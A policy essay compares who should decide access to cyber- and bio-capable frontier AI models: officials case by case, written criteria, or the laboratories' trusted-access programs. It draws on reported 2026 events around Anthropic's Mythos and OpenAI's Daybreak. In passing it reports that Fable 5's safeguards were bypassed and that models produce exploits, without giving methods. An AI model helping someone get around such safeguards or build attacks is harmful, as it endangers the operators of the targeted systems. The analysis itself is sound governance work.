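# Who Should Decide Who Gets Access to Dangerous AI Models: One Official, Written Criteria or the Laboratories

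## What is being decided, and what are the three ways of deciding it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two American laboratories at the center of this subject, sell most of their frontier models to anyone with an account. They sell a few only to users they have vetted, because the skills that make these models useful to a security engineer or a biologist would also help someone planning serious harm. There are three ways to choose those users: a minister can decide request by request, an agency can apply rules written into law, or the laboratory can use a scheme of its own. In the United States, the decision moved back and forth between companies and officials during 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called this volatility concerning.

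### Why some models do not go to everyone

The main reason is cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can use to make it misbehave, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model needed 31 minutes to produce an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Windows operating system.

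The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. AISI then tested a later snapshot of the model on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. The snapshot completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and finished the other range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are better evidence about weakly defended networks than about well-defended ones.

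This matters more for access because harmful requests often look like harmless ones. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report how, needs much the same help from a model as a thief does. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" because the capabilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. The two cases differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a filter that reads only the request cannot reliably check either. Laboratories and governments have therefore turned from judging requests to judging the people who make them.

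Refusing everybody would spare a laboratory from choosing who gets access, but it would also deny defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that early access gave them time to find and fix flaws before comparable models became generally available or reached malicious actors. That head start is probably short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control, lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal cyber tests in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI adds that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jump that came with Mythos Preview. Still, if the lead is only months, a decision that takes half a year loses most of its usefulness, even if it is correct.

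Biology is the second reason, and the public evidence for it is thinner. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a component of gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, without training for the task. Anthropic worries that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It also concedes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is only indirect evidence of that danger. OpenAI has taken a similar precaution. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services but still blocks anything associated with weaponization. The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology than in software, because a vaccine or drug takes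 far longer to produce than a software fix. The case for access in biology rests mostly on the research that would go slower without it.

### Release, version and access

Public debate about dangerous AI models tends to conflate three decisions: release (whether a model may leave the laboratory at all), version (whether it goes out with or without its safeguards), and access (which people or organizations may use it). The right body to decide access may not be the right one to decide release or version.

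Anthropic's June 2026 launch shows all three. The company released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and hand them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also describes the current Fable and Mythos as the same model, with Mythos available only to vetted organizations. At OpenAI, the version a customer gets can depend on their status. Under Daybreak, its trusted-access program for cyber work, OpenAI gives approved customers "reduced refusals" on some models that everyone else uses with standard safeguards. It also offers a few specialized cyber models only to approved organizations.

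The decisions are separate in principle, but a failure in one can undo another. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users can easily jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards, the public version may carry the risk that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Vetting the users of Mythos would then protect very little. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress toward one in a brief initial test. An access decision can also turn into a release decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, recounts that when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals, the company suspended both models for every customer to avoid compliance problems.

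Legislative proposals have concentrated on what developers must do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for a frontier AI law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. None covers who may use a finished model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) identifies the same gap in existing regulation and in the laboratories' own safety frameworks, which set duties for developers as capability rises but largely leave open who downstream may have that capability.

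RUSI distinguishes three kinds of access to a model: governments want to inspect it, independent evaluators want to test it, and defenders want to use it on their own systems. The dispute over vetting is mainly about the defenders and about biology researchers in a similar position.

### Three designs, five features

For any tiered scheme, RUSI asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria", and what recourse remains for those denied access. Those questions can be divided into five features for comparing the designs: who decides, by what criteria, whether the criteria are public, whether applicants get reasons, and whether they can challenge a refusal.

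Under case-by-case approval, a minister or other senior official decides each request on its own facts, without binding published criteria. Under codified criteria, a statute or regulation sets the conditions for access, and the decision-maker must apply them. Under a trusted-access program, a laboratory runs its own scheme for giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model.

| | Case-by-case approval | Codified criteria | Trusted-access program |
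|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A minister or senior official | An agency acting under a statute or regulation | Staff of the laboratory |
| By what criteria | The official's judgment of each case | Conditions the agency must apply | The laboratory's policy, which it can change |
| Are the criteria public? | No binding ones exist | Yes | In part |
| Does the applicant get reasons? | If the official chooses | Yes, tied to the conditions | If the laboratory chooses |
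| Can the applicant challenge a refusal? | By lobbying, or in court on narrow grounds | By appeal to a body that can check the decision against the text | Mostly by applying again |

The laboratory column covers companies with different rules. For the middle tier of its scheme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence an applicant should bring. A testing firm, for example, can show a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. The company warns that matching the list does not guarantee approval. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI names broader factors, including identity checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI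 allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. In August 2026, OpenAI offered no retries or appeals. It relaxed that rule within about three months, without needing a legislature, and could tighten it again just as fast.

Government inspection of AI models, a related field, shows the value of publishing the rules. RUSI contrasts the European Union's AI Act with a US executive order of June 2026. The Act's published articles set out the EU AI Office's powers to evaluate models, while the order uses a classified threshold to define which models the government previews. A company that thinks the AI Office has overstepped can point to the Act's text, but nobody outside the American process can make the equivalent argument, whether or not the threshold is sensible.

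### Points on a range

Few real arrangements match a column of the table exactly. A minister may have to apply published criteria, as ministers who license arms exports do in some countries. A statute may require an agency to grant access when doing so is "in the national interest", a condition so loose that it leaves almost as much to judgment as no condition. Laboratories and governments also share the work. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier of its program together with the US government. In the summer of 2026 The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the laboratories' lists of trusted partners would need explicit government approval, while a White House official described the companies' participation as "voluntary". That arrangement is formally a trusted-access program, but it works as case-by-case approval if the companies cannot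 in practice refuse.

An independent body, rather than a politician or a company, could also make the decision. Toh and Jain consider three ways of sorting AI systems into access tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in statute, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. An independent evaluation body can certify the tiers against published evidence, which is the option Toh and Jain prefer. Their proposal classifies models, not applicants, so it does not directly settle who should get access. But an independent body could vet applicants too, and if the law bound it to published conditions, this would be a form of codified criteria.

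"Ministerial" has two meanings. Ministerial approval here means approval by a minister, whose nearest American equivalent is a cabinet secretary such as the Secretary of Commerce. In US law, a "ministerial act" is nearly the opposite. It is a duty that leaves the official no discretion, such as a clerk's duty to record a deed that meets the legal requirements. In the US sense, therefore, a tightly drafted statute would produce the most "ministerial" decisions, and a minister deciding alone would produce the fewest.

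### What would count as deciding well

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone with the power to reverse it or to impose a penalty for it. A design does well if a refused applicant can learn who decided and why, and can appeal to somebody independent. It should also work for people who never applied. A hospital attacked by an approved user has at least as strong an interest in knowing how that user got approval. A detailed explanation of a refusal would teach an impostor what to fake next time. That is an argument for giving the full explanation to a reviewer with security clearance and a shorter version to the applicant, but a weak argument for having no reviewer.

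Capture happens when a decision-maker comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to regulate, and politicization happens when decisions depend on political loyalty, favor or grievance. A design resists both if two applicants who differ only in their connections get the same answer, and if that answer would stay the same under a new minister or governing party. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if risk measures can also serve as political leverage over industry, access restrictions need scrutiny for their effect on democratic accountability and concentrated power as well as on technical grounds.

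Pressure can also run from government to company. RUSI uses "capture" for the danger that officials will get their way with laboratories one at a time, because there is no common standard and each laboratory negotiates alone. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to favor some applicants. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee entry to Daybreak, but its life-science program is only for institutions that already have service agreements, and they request an application through their account representative. This may simply be a convenient way to deal with known customers, but it excludes qualified institutions that are not customers.

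A reliable method of deciding rarely makes either of two errors, approving an applicant who will misuse the model (a false approval) or refusing one who would not (a false refusal). With the same information about applicants, a stricter threshold reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. Reducing both requires better information or better use of it. When dangerous applicants are rare, even a fairly good screen refuses mostly honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them would misuse the model. A screen that stops nine in ten of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects one in ten of the honest ones will refuse 108 people, 99 of them honest, and still admit one dangerous applicant.

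Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. One false approval might lead to an attack on a power grid, while ninety-nine false refusals might leave ninety-nine organizations, some of them hospitals or water companies, slower to find their own flaws. A design does well on this test if it keeps both errors low for the applicants who matter most, and does so before the head start runs out. This is hard to measure because refused applicants can seldom prove that they would have behaved, and competent attackers hide their misuse. A program's approval rate is therefore almost no evidence of how well it screens. Even the known failures are ambiguous. OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak in 2026 after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. The fault may have let in people who meant harm, or only people whose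 paperwork was incomplete.

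## How did approval by US officials work in 2026?

In June 2026, US officials began deciding which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a legally binding letter. OpenAI complied with a request from two White House offices. Both happened within four weeks of an executive order that made cooperation between the government and the laboratories voluntary.

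### The executive order of June 2

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Much of it concerns the defense of government networks. In Section 3, which covers frontier models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary process with AI developers, in consultation with several other offices.

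The process starts with a classified test of a model's cyber skills. If the model passes a set threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". A developer that has joined the scheme then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore run before even the trusted partners get the model. A water company on the list could wait up to a month longer than it would under a laboratory's own program, and a month is a noticeable part of a head start that may last only months.

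The partners' purpose under the order is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. Neither passage sets a test that an applicant could pass or fail. The order also does not settle who prevails if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model either.

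David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had pushed for the licensing clause that ends section 3. Under the clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not remove powers that agencies already had, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves them. Those included the Commerce Department's power to license exports. When Lutnick imposed a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later, he arguably acted against the spirit of the order, but not against its text.

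### The letter to Anthropic

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, normally works through published rules about goods, destinations and users. It can also use an "is-informed" letter to notify a single company that it now needs a license for exports that didn't require one under the published rules. The regulation Lutnick cited allows BIS to do this when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

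Commerce was already using is-informed letters before 2026. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, does not make them public, and often follows them with a public rule. The letters suit emergencies because officials can bind a company at once without first defining a technical threshold for the whole industry. Without that threshold, other companies get little guidance.

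Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had to apply, "until further notice", for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States too, because releasing controlled technology to them there can count as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

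Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This happened largely because the government used export law, which sorts people by nationality, a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a hacking tool. Taken literally, the letter let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but cut off a Canadian bank's security team. In practice, it also took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders whom Trump had set out to help ten days earlier.

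Lutnick described the danger in general terms but did not present the evidence. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also finds that a ban on nationals of every foreign country does not match the rule he cited, which concerns a defined set of countries.

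A second legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Lutnick also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic complied with the letter, but one of its customers challenged it in court.

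### The administration's reasons

Officials acted after Amazon told them about a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained, however, that weaker models already on the market could do everything the report described. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks.

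The argument for a short delay is serious, because if a model can find flaws faster than agencies can fix them, a delay gives the agencies time, which is most useful at the very beginning. A published rule would probably have taken longer to write than the episode lasted. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave a factual basis to the fear about foreign intelligence services.

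The argument is weaker as a defense of what the letter did. Defenders wanted Mythos for hardening networks, and the shutdown took it from them for two weeks. Anthropic also had a fair complaint about consistency. It argued that if any narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, no frontier laboratory could release anything, since none knows how to build perfect safeguards. Anthropic still said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

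### From a shutdown to a list

Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, began talks with Anthropic's executives at once, spending several hours on calls with them that Saturday, according to Fortune's *Anthropic rushes to put out its latest fire in Washington* (2026). Outsiders could not tell what the company had to do to have access to its models restored. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what criteria he would use for restoring access, how long it would take, and who in the administration would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), requested a reply by June 26.

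On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter. An annex named the partners, more than 100 US institutions including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to these organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. It still needed one to give the model to anyone else, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

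The permission was easy to withdraw. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A hospital that rebuilt its security work around Mythos could not have been sure of keeping access.

Lutnick justified the decision by citing the safeguards around the model and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Both reasons concern Anthropic and do not explain why one utility was in the annex and another was not. The closest thing to a known criterion is concern about China. Semafor reported that US officials had objected to Mythos partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Organizations in allied countries had to wait,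 and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X, which said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 returned on July 1.

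In return, Anthropic had added a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. By its account, government researchers thought both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to know whether officials relented because of the classifier, the wider commitments or simply the passage of time.

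Anthropic was still consulting the government about whom to let in after the license requirement ended. In the same announcement, it said it was coordinating with officials to restore access for the other domestic and foreign members of Project Glasswing.

### OpenAI's twenty customers

As OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6, it received a request from two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They wanted the company to start by releasing the model only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the administration made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure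 of the safeguards on any model that capable.

The preview opened to around 20 companies on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. As OpenAI understood the procedure, the company sent names to the government, which sent back feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

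OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* puts it more mildly, saying only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI could have shared the names without needing permission for them. If it had admitted a customer whom officials opposed, that would show it didn't need permission, but no such case has come to light. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no letter compelled it. But it had just watched Anthropic lose two models for two weeks, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

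OpenAI's tests had put GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, below the company's highest level of cyber risk. The model found bugs in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and it gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it did not want government approval of customers to become the "long-term default", because defenders and other users would have to wait.

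While the 20 companies used the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies."

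OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. Altman named Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the officials he dealt with, but did not say what the company had changed. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The officials were quick, since the limited phase lasted 13 days. It is harder to call the process understandable or fair when the government denies that it made a decision.

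The White House denial does not fit the record. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 a week earlier, and his June 26 letter had granted permission organization by organization. The denial is defensible in a narrow legal sense, because no published rule required OpenAI to ask permission.

Both episodes also provide limited evidence about vetting users. Officials spent most of their effort on the models and their safeguards, and used the lists only until they were satisfied with those. There is no public account of how anyone checked a particular customer. Senior officials could also look over twenty names, or even a hundred, themselves, but a program with thousands of applicants would need staff and some written guidance for them.

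### Gold Eagle and the August framework

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The White House (2026) described it as a system for receiving reports of flaws, checking them and sending out fixes in order of priority. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The launch announcement contained nothing about approving access to models.

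Three days later, CNBC linked Gold Eagle to the reported approval of the laboratories' partner lists. According to The Next Web, one of CNBC's two sources said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of those approvals. Quartz (2026), which also summarized the CNBC report, describes a central government body with authority over which partners join a model's launch.

The evidence that Gold Eagle reviews partner lists is weak. It comes from anonymous sources, and the order puts the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in different sections. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have leading roles in both tasks, so the same officials could run the clearinghouse and review the lists without any document giving Gold Eagle that power. The evidence that officials review the lists is stronger, because Anthropic says it considers applications for its highest access tier jointly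 with the government.

On August 4, officials at the White House presented the framework promised in the June order to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The officials decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public would not learn which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Companies that weren't invited did not know its contents either. A group of senators asked the administration to clarify its policy and work with Congress on a public framework.

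Known details of the framework come from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can access them and detailed logs of who does. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. Axios could not establish which organizations would count as trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

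US officials may have good reason to keep the cyber threshold secret, since adversaries could learn from it what the NSA considers dangerous. They have less reason to hide what qualifies an organization as a trusted partner. A hospital could learn that it needs a security team and a clean ownership record without learning anything about the NSA's tests.

Two months later, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 9, 2026) still found no established criteria for the trusted-partner title. It proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organization does.

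### How far did one person decide?

The two Anthropic letters come closest to decisions by one official. Lutnick signed both and wrote in the first person about what he had determined and what he could change. The regulation gives BIS the power to issue such letters, but the secretary used it himself.

Even so, Lutnick did not work alone. Anthropic says it dealt with the National Cyber Director's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies as the administration developed its approach. In his post about Fable 5, Lutnick wrote of ensuring "alignment across the US Government", which suggests that other departments had to agree or at least could object. How much influence each had is unknown, and Lutnick may have made the choice himself or signed what a group had decided.

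The decision in OpenAI's case was more collective. Two White House offices made the request, CAISI did the testing, and Altman negotiated with two cabinet secretaries. When Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24, he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. This suggests he was acting more as a coordinator than as a minister deciding on his own authority.

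Involving more offices probably brought in more expertise and made it harder for one official to decide on a whim. It also made the decision harder to trace. Anthropic had a signed letter it could show to a judge or a member of Congress. A company that officials struck from OpenAI's list would have had no such document and would not have known which of at least four offices had objected.

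## How do laboratories choose whom to trust?

OpenAI had been vetting users for more than four months by June 2026, when US officials reviewed the list of customers it had drawn up. Anthropic had been vetting users since April, and Google started in September. All three favor organizations that defend important systems, but they differ in how many they give access to and how much they reveal about their choices.

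### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in early April, when it announced Mythos Preview, and chose the partners itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the partners' work, mostly scanning their own code for flaws.

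On June 2 the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new group included industries that the first had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners have in common that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

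That criterion measures how much good a partner could do with the model, but it is a poor guide to how safely the partner will handle it. A telephone company with 100 million customers may also have thousands of employees and old, insecure systems. Anthropic therefore requires new partners to meet its security requirements before they get access, but it did not specify them in either announcement. It also did not explain how it monitors partners or what would make it remove one.

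BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organizations it added in June, although a spokesperson said they included government bodies. The secrecy is defensible because thieves could use a list of organizations with Mythos to choose targets. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the partners meet Anthropic's own test.

A bigger limitation is the program's size. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but its 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of them. It planned to reach many of the others through its Cyber Verification Program.

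### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI planned for a larger group from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company would check users' identities, use automated monitoring to detect suspicious activity, and reserve its more permissive models for an invited group. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, seven of them banks.

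The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Adults can apply for themselves, while companies and governments apply for their staff. OpenAI may ask an organization about its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers but not how it weighs them, and warns that approval is "not automatic". Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

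OpenAI's Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for building exploits and simulating attacks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time without Daybreak and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model that comes with Red, complied 95.0% of the time.

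Blue removes filters that get in the way of everyday defensive work, but it would give a criminal little extra help with these attacks. A criminal with access to Red would have a model that almost never refuses to help with them. Daybreak's safety therefore depends mostly on how well OpenAI vets Red applicants.

The entry rules for Red are tighter. Only businesses can apply, though some individuals have access as exceptions. Customers need separate approval for the strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies their security setup before they can use it. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. In November, OpenAI gave the model to only a small group of Red customers and planned to add the rest over several weeks.

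After approving customers, OpenAI continues to monitor their use and holds them to legal attestations about what they will do. Since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. It can also revoke people's access, as it did after finding the fault in its verification process.

Smaller organizations can benefit from a model without direct access to it. In June, OpenAI began letting security vendors use GPT-5.5 in their products and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains that the vendor's customers get the defensive benefit while the vendor keeps direct access. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major vendors in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI's announcements name many of these partners but do not give the total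 number of approved users.

### Google's program, and biology

Google launched its Fairwind Program on September 2. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders. Some members get a specialized Gemini model to use inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and patching flaws. Shao reports that by November Google was also offering vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

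Fairwind may be the largest program of known size. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026) reports more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June, though the figure comes from an automated news summary. Google's categories show which kinds of organization it wants, but a hospital cannot tell from them what it would have to prove to get access.

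OpenAI runs several small programs in biology. Its trusted access program for biology research requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and to prove that they are authorized to apply for their organization. The research must also fit the institution's mission. That last condition is easier to check than a promise to use a hacking tool defensively, because a laboratory that works on viruses usually has publications, funders and a history. It is also harder for a new company or an independent researcher to meet, because they may have none of these.

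In its separate program for institutions that already have service agreements, OpenAI also considers each institution's biosafety and security controls. Eligible institutions can request GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research, and a staff member reviews each request. OpenAI also extends trusted access to vetted developers and government partners who build tools against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

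### Weighing the model against the user

These programs resemble an approach called differential access, which a policy framework set out in 2025. The aim is to give defenders better AI tools than attackers can get, and the framework offers developers three ways of doing it:

- **Promote access.** For a model that adds little danger, the developer releases it widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with subsidies.
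- **Manage access.** For a riskier model, the developer checks identities, controls what each user can do, and gives priority to defenders whose work protects others.
- **Deny by default.** For a model with attack skills comparable to a nation-state's, the developer admits only a few closely vetted and monitored defenders.

To choose among these approaches, a developer first assesses what the model can do and what defenders are meant to achieve with it. It then rates the defenders on how critical their role is and how securely they can use the model. The more capable the model, the better a defender's security usually has to be. A large software supplier would rate much better on both than a corner shop. Glasswing is close to denial by default, while Daybreak Blue is a form of managed access.

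The difficult cases are organizations such as rural hospitals and small water companies, which are critical but often have weak security. Someone may steal their access if they get the model, but without it they remain easy targets. One option in the framework is for a single operator, perhaps a government, to keep control of the model and carry out test attacks on other organizations' behalf. OpenAI's arrangement with security vendors is similar, but it uses many private companies instead of a single operator.

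The framework is valuable because it accounts for the security that may be lost when a developer refuses access. It criticizes developers for deciding mainly on a model's harmful uses without asking which defenders could use it safely. But neither rating measures honesty, so developers have to screen separately for people who might misuse the model, even at a well-run company with a critical role. The framework is also mainly advice to developers, and it largely assumes that they will choose who gets access.

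### Trusted users abroad

In April, OpenAI began briefing America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). It wanted to vet them and sign them up for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. American agencies that applied went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

By June 22, OpenAI had trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It described its relationship with Britain more loosely, as a growing partnership on cyber and testing. In April it had given AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model, not to defend British networks.

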